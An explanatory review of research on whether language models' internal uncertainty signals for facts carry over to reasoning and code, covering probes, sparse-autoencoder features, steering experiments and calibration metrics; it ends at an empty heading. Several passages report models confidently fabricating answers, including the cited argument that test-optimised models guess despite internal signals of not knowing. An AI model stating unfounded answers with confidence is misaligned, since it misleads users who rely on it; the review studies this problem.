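# Do a language model's uncertainty signals for facts carry over to reasoning and planning?

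## What an uncertainty signal is, and what it would mean for one to transfer

A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty signal is anything inside the model, or in its output, that tracks how likely its answer is to be wrong. Some of these signals separate facts that a model can recall from facts that it cannot. It is much less clear whether the same signals predict errors in multi-step reasoning, code, planning and the long runs of software agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions.

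Two failures show why the answer is not obvious. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A calculation can go wrong even when no information is missing. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) give models two starting numbers and a list of arithmetic steps, each of which combines two earlier results. Suppose a model writes 54 for 7 × 8 at step four of ten. It may do the other nine steps correctly and still return a wrong number, and nothing in the text marks the error. Models that help solve open problems in mathematics still make such errors when they do arithmetic without tools,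 according to *Close enough?* (2026).

In the birthday example, the model can't recall the date, and that is true before it writes a word. In the calculation, the prompt supplies every rule and number, and the error occurs while the model is working through the steps, perhaps hundreds of words into the reply. A signal that tracks whether a name is familiar has no obvious reason to track multiplication errors too, but it could if models maintain some general estimate of how reliable their output is.

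### Hidden states, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state or activation. Each layer updates this list, partly using information from earlier tokens. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

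A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. In early work, researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic category or sentence length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). To train a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on many questions, save one hidden state for each, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to separate the two groups.

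The simplest such probe is a difference of two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states of the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, average those of the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect)

The result, w, is a correctness direction, a direction in hidden-state space along which right and wrong answers separate. A new hidden state h receives a score according to how far along this direction it lies from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

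score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones, then w would be (2, 0) and the midpoint would be (2, 1). A new state of (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, a little to the correct side. Its second number is far from the 1 in both averages, but this doesn't affect the score because the second entry of w is 0.

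This score is a distance, and it can take any value. Logistic regression, the other common linear probe, learns w and a constant b from labelled examples and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute much of the distinction between right and wrong answers itself. If a single direction separates them, the hidden state holds the information in an accessible form. Even a linear probe can mislead, because with thousands of numbers in each state, some direction will separate the training examples by chance. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence until it also works on new examples.

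A probe finds only the property that its labels mark, but a sparse autoencoder can find features without labels. This network learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. People can often work out what a feature represents from the passages on which it is active. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find known-entity features, which are active when a model recognises a name it can recall facts about. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the circuit through which similar features lead a model to answer or decline.

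Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states, or subtracts one, and compares the model's output with its output without the change. Ablation is similar, but the experimenter removes only a feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the hidden state.

### Signals in the output

Other signals require no access to hidden states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list three. The first is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. The second is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model gives in words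 or numbers when asked. The third is behaviour, which includes hedging and abstaining. A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies that the question has no answer.

These signals can differ from one another and from a probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) therefore distinguishes the confidence a model states from the correctness that a probe can read in its hidden states. One explanation for the gap is how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models optimised for such tests will guess. A model could therefore give a date for a birthday even when it has a good internal signal that it does not know the date.

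### Measuring a signal

A good signal can mean one that puts right answers above wrong ones, or one whose numbers are accurate probabilities. Researchers measure the ordering with AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = P(score of a random right answer > score of a random wrong answer)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. AUROC requires no cut-off between "confident" and "unsure", and it stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. It does depend on which answers are compared. A pooled AUROC compares attempts at many different problems, while a within-problem AUROC compares only attempts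 by one model at the same problem.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted or stated probabilities and actual success rates. Among all the answers to which a calibrated signal gives 0.7, 70% are right. The usual measure of departures from this is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by their probability, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average probability, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bin:

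ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A score of zero is perfect. The score depends on where the bins begin and end. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out a worse defect: a signal that assigns the model's average accuracy to every answer looks well calibrated but gives no information about which answers are wrong.

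The Brier score responds to both kinds of fault. It is the average squared distance between the probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the signal gives it p, the expected penalty works out at q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The signal can affect only the last term, and that term vanishes when p equals q, so exaggeration never pays on average. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Developers can also use it as a training reward, as Hathidara (2026) does in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*

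A signal can rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets three right. A probe gives the right answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, and the wrong ones 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1.0. To measure calibration, we can group the answers into bins of width 0.1 and compare each bin's average probability with its accuracy. The gap is 0.85 for the bin with the seven wrong answers and 0.04 for the bin with the three right ones. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.61. If the probe instead gave every answer a probability of 0.3, the calibration error would be 0, but AUROC would fall to 0.5 because the answers would all be tied.

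| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated but perfectly ordered probe | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Constant 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |

The constant scores better on both measures based on probabilities, but it is useless for finding errors. The probe would catch all seven if someone knew to set the cut-off at 0.9. An engineer who naturally assumed that anything above 0.5 is more likely right than wrong would set the cut-off there and catch none.

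If a signal's scores are on the wrong scale, researchers can often fix them by using labelled answers from the same task to learn a new mapping from scores to probabilities. But a mapping that preserves the order of the scores can't make them better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a correction fitted to one set of questions tends to work poorly on another. For this reason, some researchers report only how well the scores rank answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures ranking, because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

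### When the signal is read

An uncertainty signal read before the model answers can depend only on the prompt. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, read the signal at the last token of the question. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so repeated attempts at one prompt can differ, but the hidden state at the end of the question is the same for all of them. The best possible signal at this point is therefore the share of attempts that succeed, P(correct | x), where x is the prompt, which cannot distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same prompt.

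During the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, a signal can draw on the steps so far. It may estimate whether the current step is sound or whether the final outcome will be successful, and the two are easy to confuse. To judge individual steps, Panda and colleagues check each written value against the result of applying the prescribed operation to the model's own earlier values, so a step that only inherits a mistake counts as correct and the first actual error can be identified. To predict the final outcome, Hathidara has an agent state, with each action, the probability that the whole task will succeed. For long tasks, the final outcome is often the only usable label, since many different actions may be reasonable at any point.

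A signal read after the answer can use the chain of thought z and the answer y as well as x, so its target becomes P(correct | x, z, y). *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), for instance, probes the hidden state when the model has a finished program in its context and is about to judge it. Xi and colleagues take their reading slightly earlier, at the last token before the answer, when the reasoning is complete.

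Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence before thinking and confidence after answering are estimates of different quantities, and the ten-step calculation supports this. Suppose the model gets each step right 95% of the time, its slips are independent, and it never corrects them. Before it starts, its chance of success is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. After six correct steps, the chance rises to 0.81. After one slip, it drops almost to zero, because the final answer can be right only if a second error happens to cancel the first. Before the model starts, no signal can do better than assigning 0.60 to every attempt, but that signal cannot detect the slip at step four.

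When a model is asked for someone's birthday, much of what determines whether it will answer correctly is already in place once it has processed the name. Comparing a signal read before the answer on trivia with one read after the answer on code therefore changes both the task and when the signal is read, and either could explain a difference in the results.

### Three senses of transfer

Suppose researchers fit a probe on trivia questions, freeze it, and apply it to hidden states from mathematics problems. "The signal transfers" can mean any of three things.

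Transfer may mean that the scores still usually rank right answers above wrong ones, so that AUROC on the mathematics stays well above 0.5. We can call this ranking transfer. It is enough for someone who wants to send the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a human reviewer.

Transfer may mean that the probabilities still hold, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time on the new task. This is scale transfer, and an agent that may act only when its chance of success exceeds 95% depends on it. Scale transfer can easily fail with the logistic probe. If the hidden states for mathematics are all shifted by the same vector relative to those for trivia, w · h changes by the same amount for every problem. This raises or lowers every probability without changing their order.

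Finally, a signal may transfer causally, meaning that changing it changes what the model does on the new task. If steering towards the "incorrect" end of the direction makes a model decline questions about people, the same steering might make it decline a mathematics problem, recheck a step or state a lower confidence. This kind of transfer concerns how the model treats its own answer, so we should not expect steering towards the "correct" end to make it calculate 7 × 8 correctly.

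A result in one of these senses does not settle the others. The inflated probe in the example above ranks perfectly, but its scale is wrong. Good ranking does not establish causation either. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) sets out the old criticism that a probe may show that a hidden state contains information without showing that the model uses it. For example, a probe might predict errors by detecting the length of a problem, because long problems go wrong more often, even if length does not affect the model's decisions to abstain. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that inspecting the probe's weights will not resolve the matter, since the features that line up best with a probe need not be the ones that drive the output. Only intervention can show which features do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends on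 similar grounds treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about causes.

A direction could also cause a model to decline problems without ranking them by how likely the model is to get them wrong. For example, steering along it might make the model more inclined to decline any problem, whether trivia or mathematics.

If a new probe fitted on mathematics problems predicts mathematical errors, hidden states contain information about those errors. People can mistake this for transfer, but the information may not lie along the direction that works for facts. Only the frozen probe can test whether it does.

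### Three views

On one view, a single confidence signal serves all tasks, so a correctness direction learned from trivia should also separate sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues favour a second view, that each kind of task has its own signal, with factual and arithmetical correctness lying along different directions in hidden-state space. Sceptics can draw on *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) to argue that probes of reasoning mostly detect how hard a problem is, which another model's hidden states reveal about as well. On this third view, the probes do not tap privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that no other model's hidden states contain.

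## How a model detects that it does not know a fact

The best-understood uncertainty signal separates names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. Researchers have traced enough of this mechanism to say roughly what information its parts need, so it is a good starting point for asking whether it could work on anything other than names.

### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, along with details such as birthplaces, directors and release dates. They had two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters), complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its details right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. These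 labels are rough, since a model may guess a common birthplace correctly, or may have learned about a song but not the details tested.

The team then read the hidden state at the last token of each name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. They used published sparse autoencoders for each layer to split these hidden states into features, and gave every feature a separation score:

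s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

For example, a feature that is active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown players would score 0.7 on players. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random text.

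The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top feature for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top one for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The activity of these features was at most weakly correlated with the probability that the model had assigned to the token it was reading. The correlation never exceeded 0.07 in either Gemma model or in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the features do more than detect improbable strings of letters. The team also tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of these titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. In the 9B model, the known-entity feature was active on 22%, so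 it sometimes activates on unfamiliar titles.

### From recognition to refusal

The features came from the base models, which Google had trained only to continue text. Ferrando and colleagues tested the features' effects in the chat versions, which Google had also trained to decline some questions they could not answer. They steered Gemma 2 2B by adding the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. Steering raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

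Steering with the known-entity feature had the opposite effect in one example. The model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when steered. On average, however, this steering reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did not reduce them at all.

The team also edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests that chat training used a distinction already present in the base model rather than creating a new one.

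Steering along a direction that produces refusal at one strength can produce a new fabrication at a slightly higher one. Without steering, the model answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such details, and at 400 that it could find no information about him. At 500 it fabricated again, calling him a professional soccer player.

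Ferrando and colleagues also looked at how these features affect recall. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract facts from that token and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, head 5 in layer 18 promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and head 3 in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

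Both heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of ten random features did. In the 9B model, the top unknown-entity feature beat only one of ten random features, though the next-ranked feature beat nine.

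These heads would have little to retrieve for an invented name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) puts real and invented names in identical sentences, compares their hidden states in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and identifies the words that the difference promotes. Tesla's name produced "alternating current" and Curie's produced "radioactivity", while invented names such as Halvard Kessler produced only fragments of names.

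### Declining by default

Researchers at Anthropic found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the activity of other features and the probability of the next token. They tested the model on which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name it does not recognise. When they gave it a plain-text sentence to complete, it wrote "Pickleball". When they put the question to the assistant, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

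The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features that are apparently active by default on any request to the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthened the "can't answer" features. Known-entity and "known answer" features inhibit both groups. When the question was about Michael Jordan, these inhibitory features were active, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model replied "Basketball".

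The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-entity and "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, even though the account suggests it should. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

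If this account is right, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question unless something indicates that it knows the answer. It therefore does not need to detect its ignorance in order to decline, and it will guess when that indication is wrong.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The Anthropic researchers found such a case when they asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Several features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. The model apparently answered because it recognised Karpathy's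 name, although it could not recall a paper by him.

Errors about familiar subjects may be hard to detect because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that rest on a strong learned association with the subject from those that do not. For example, the association between Barack Obama and Chicago helps a model say where Obama began his political career, but it could also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace. The study found that errors based on such associations closely resemble correct recall in internal processing and in the geometry of hidden states. A signal that detects whether the model is recalling something would therefore miss these errors.

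Familiarity can also lead a model to name the wrong person. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. Associations with Elon Musk grow more prominent from layer to layer, and the model ends up assigning "Musk" a far higher probability than "Ganor" as the next token.

However, fame alone does not explain such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists in which one candidate was right and another wrong. In every setting, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply favoured famous names. For one version of Claude, the error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when it was not. Perhaps models know enough about very famous scientists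 to rule them out. The riskiest names may then be those that a model recognises well enough not to refuse, but knows few facts about.

A better signal would respond to the particular question as well as to the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. They excluded refusals, read the hidden state after the whole question, and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it is also active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This makes it a more plausible candidate for a general uncertainty signal than the features for names, but they tested how well it predicts errors only on questions about entities. They also cautioned that a model's ability to distinguish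 known entities from unknown ones may be specific to factual recall.

### Newer and larger models

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino also found the features for names in Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained for reasoning that is more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. A linear probe reached 0.89, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

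*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families (Gemma-4, Qwen3, and the Polish-adapted Bielik and PLLuM) on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Probes that read the hidden state before the answer separated real from invented names in every family, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each. Spelling accounts for some of this, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79.

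The models did not reliably act on this signal. On a subset of these names, Gemma-4-12B refused in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities and 246 of 400 about invented ones. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never refused in 1,600 answers each. Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity, because it declined more than half the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities. Its training seems to have made it especially cautious about biographies.

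Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction from unfamiliar to familiar names. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way cut refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Brzezinka tested only 42 athletes per group and had used the same athletes to define the direction.

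The same study shows that recognising a name is different from knowing a fact. In Bielik-11B, the probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.93, but predicted which real entities the model would get wrong with an AUROC of only 0.76. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.81 on the second task, but its advantage over the probe was not statistically significant.

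### Whether models rely on these features

Steering pushes a feature to values that it may never reach on ordinary text, so steering can show that a feature is able to change behaviour without showing that it normally does. Because of this problem, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the original features in Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed both main findings. The known-entity and unknown-entity features separated known from unknown entities with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, and steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%.

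They then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the last token of the name only. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from no change. When they set the feature to the extreme value that the original steering had reached, abstention rose by 12 points. The original method also changed the tokens after the name and had an effect of 46 points, much of which probably came from those later tokens.

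A more exact test exchanges natural values between pairs of questions. Che and Li matched questions about known names with questions about unknown ones, copied a feature's value from the unknown name to the known name, and calculated how much of the difference in abstention this reproduced:

share installed = (increase in abstention on known names) / (abstention on unknown names − abstention on known names)

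If the feature accounted for the whole difference, the share would be 1. The reverse test copies the value from the known name to the unknown one and measures how much of the difference disappears. In Gemma, abstention differed by 27.7 points between the two groups, so a share of 0.12 is an increase of about 3 points. Che and Li also tested directions defined by the difference between two averages, like the simple probe described earlier.

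| What Che and Li exchanged | Share installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects of the single features was statistically distinguishable from zero. The directions accounted for more of the difference, but in opposite ways. In Llama, copying the value for an unknown name was almost enough to produce the usual abstention, yet removing it from unknown names changed little. This could happen if several parts of the model carry the same information and the others compensate when one is removed. Such redundancy could also explain why Ferrando and colleagues cut refusals sharply by blocking a direction throughout the model, while Che and Li had little effect by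 changing it at one token.

One of their tests measured how accurately Gemma answered, rather than whether it refused. Gemma was 11 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as BFP4F. Copying the full hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. This feature therefore accompanies the facts in the hidden state but does not supply them.

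Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detecting invented entities and declining to answer about them. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as "Norlandia", from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.0). But adding the average difference between the two groups' hidden states to the model's hidden state made it refuse less often. One direction that distinguished the groups was nearly perpendicular to a direction that promotes refusal, with a cosine of 0.12. Across four models, the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20.

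The score was perfect partly because the examples were easy. The length of the name token's vector before the first layer was enough to sort 83% of cases correctly. The small cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks. Galeone and colleagues found that cosine does not predict whether steering will work. In Brzezinka's experiment, the direction that strongly controlled refusals was also nearly perpendicular to that model's refusal direction.

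Models therefore detect unfamiliar names reliably, but no single feature accounts for most of the influence on refusal. If steering with a known-entity feature changed how a model treats mathematics problems, the result would mean little unless the same change also occurred at activation levels the feature normally reaches.

### Answerability beyond names

A question can also be unanswerable because the prompt leaves out necessary information. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether one signal covers both cases in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They selected features and fitted linear probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages paired with questions they may or may not answer. They then tested both the features and the probes on four other datasets. Two used passages with different styles of question, one asked for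 the ages of celebrities and of people with invented names, and one contained equations. An unanswerable equation might define n and u and then ask for n × t.

On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. At layer 31, several features and the probe also did well on the equations. Some features worked on celebrities, but the probe did poorly there. The features failed on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Transfer was generally worse at layer 20. Fitting on BoolQ instead of SQuAD also made performance on the other datasets much worse, although the task was nominally the same.

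When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features in Gemma with more than 80% accuracy, but at layer 20 these were not the features they had found with SQuAD. Combining several SQuAD features did not help. The model appears to represent several kinds of unanswerability, and training on one does not reliably find the others.

*HalluSAE* (2026) points to a similar division among factual errors. It links some features to answers that get a number wrong and different ones to answers that confuse one entity with another.

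The success on equations is the closest of these results to mathematics, but it concerns missing information. A model can detect that n × t has no answer just by detecting that the prompt never defines t, without multiplying anything. The test therefore does not show whether the signal would detect a multiplication error.

### Analysis: what could take the place of the name?

This explanation is an inference from the mechanism, not an experimental result. Recognising a name is useful evidence that the model knows facts about it, because names that appear often in training text usually appear alongside facts. The model also reads the name before it answers, so it has this evidence in time to avoid guessing.

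A calculation such as 4,837 × 9,216 lacks both advantages. The model has seen every digit and the multiplication sign many times, so nothing in the prompt is unfamiliar. Having seen many multiplications also doesn't mean that it will get this one right. If recognising a type of problem suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, as recognising Karpathy's name did, then difficult arithmetic resembles a question about a familiar person when the model doesn't know the relevant fact. The model would try to answer whether or not it was likely to succeed.

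The type of problem could still serve as a warning. A model might learn that it often fails at multiplying four-digit numbers, just as it might learn that it knows little about minor athletes. But this signal, like any read before the answer, could reflect only the model's average success on such problems.

To detect a slip in a particular attempt, a model needs evidence that appears during the work. Once it has written "7 × 8 = 54", it can read the equation back, and may recognize the error because it has so often seen 56 in that position. Recognition could work here much as it does for names. It would not help with a long product the model has never seen, because checking the result would require redoing at least part of the calculation. The model's hidden state may also carry evidence of a slip if 54 and 56 were almost equally probable when it chose the token, but this evidence would be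 absent if the model confidently applied the wrong rule.

None of these sources gives a reason to expect the known-entity feature to be active or inactive in the right places. A shared signal could still arise later. Unfamiliar names, undefined variables and doubtful steps might each have their own detector, and all of these detectors might feed the same "can't answer" features. A probe fitted at the last token of a name would then fail on calculations, but one fitted just before the model answers or declines might transfer.

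## The view that one confidence signal serves facts and reasoning

Perhaps the best reason to expect a shared signal is that a model can answer, hedge, check again or decline, whatever makes it unsure. Many tasks also mix recall with calculation. A physics problem may depend on a constant the model is unsure of, and a program on the exact name of a library function, so a model with separate measures of confidence would still have to combine them to judge the whole answer. If models do this, a signal fitted on trivia should also pick out failures in mathematics and code. But the argument shows only that a shared signal would be useful, and training may not produce one.

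### Predicting success from trivia to code

In an early test, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. The researchers called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they added to the training data 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was 2/3.

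They read P(IK) from a small extra output at the last token of the question. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone, then tested it on arithmetic, Python functions, grade-school word problems (GSM8K), and filling in a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA). They also trained a second version on all of these tasks except GSM8K. For scoring, they counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

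| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

The trivia predictor ranked questions better than chance on every task, and it generally transferred better in larger models. Its probabilities transferred badly. On arithmetic it ranked questions almost as well as the version trained on arithmetic, yet its Brier score was more than four times as high. On LAMBADA its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always predicting 0.5, because it gave nearly every passage a low probability. On the other new tasks, too, it was mostly underconfident. (The GSM8K Brier scores are flattering,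 since the model failed most of those problems and the predictor gave them low probabilities.)

The arithmetic result may be partly due to how easy it is to recognize harder sums. A predictor that gave lower scores to sums with longer numbers would do well without estimating whether the model can carry out the steps. The difficulty of a word problem is less obvious from its text, and the AUROC for word problems was only 0.624.

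Hints gave better evidence that P(IK) responds to the content of a problem. When Kadavath and colleagues added part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, P(IK) generally rose, and it rose further as they revealed more. They also tested misleading hints with the version trained on four tasks. Solutions that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than correct ones but still partly misled the predictor, and hints taken from other problems reduced P(IK). Source material also raised P(IK) on trivia. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

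They also asked whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is. They trained predictors for two models, A and B, which were the same size but had learned from different text, and compared P(IK) on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. On questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The predictors therefore captured some information specific to each model, but not much. This test covered only trivia, so it doesn't show whether the transfer to mathematics and code involved any self-knowledge.

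A signal read after the answer gave similar results. The researchers showed the model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. On trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic, word problems and code, the 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be right when it gave "true" a probability above 0.5. Worked examples from the same task helped mainly by improving calibration, and did less to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. We would expect this if a model can already judge its answers on many tasks but has to learn, for each task, how to express that judgment as an accurate probability.

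In the P(IK) experiments, a model learned to predict its own success on trivia, and this skill partly carried over to reasoning. But the team adjusted all of the model's weights during this training, instead of fitting a probe to the hidden states of a frozen model, so the training may have created the shared signal.

### Learning one direction from many datasets

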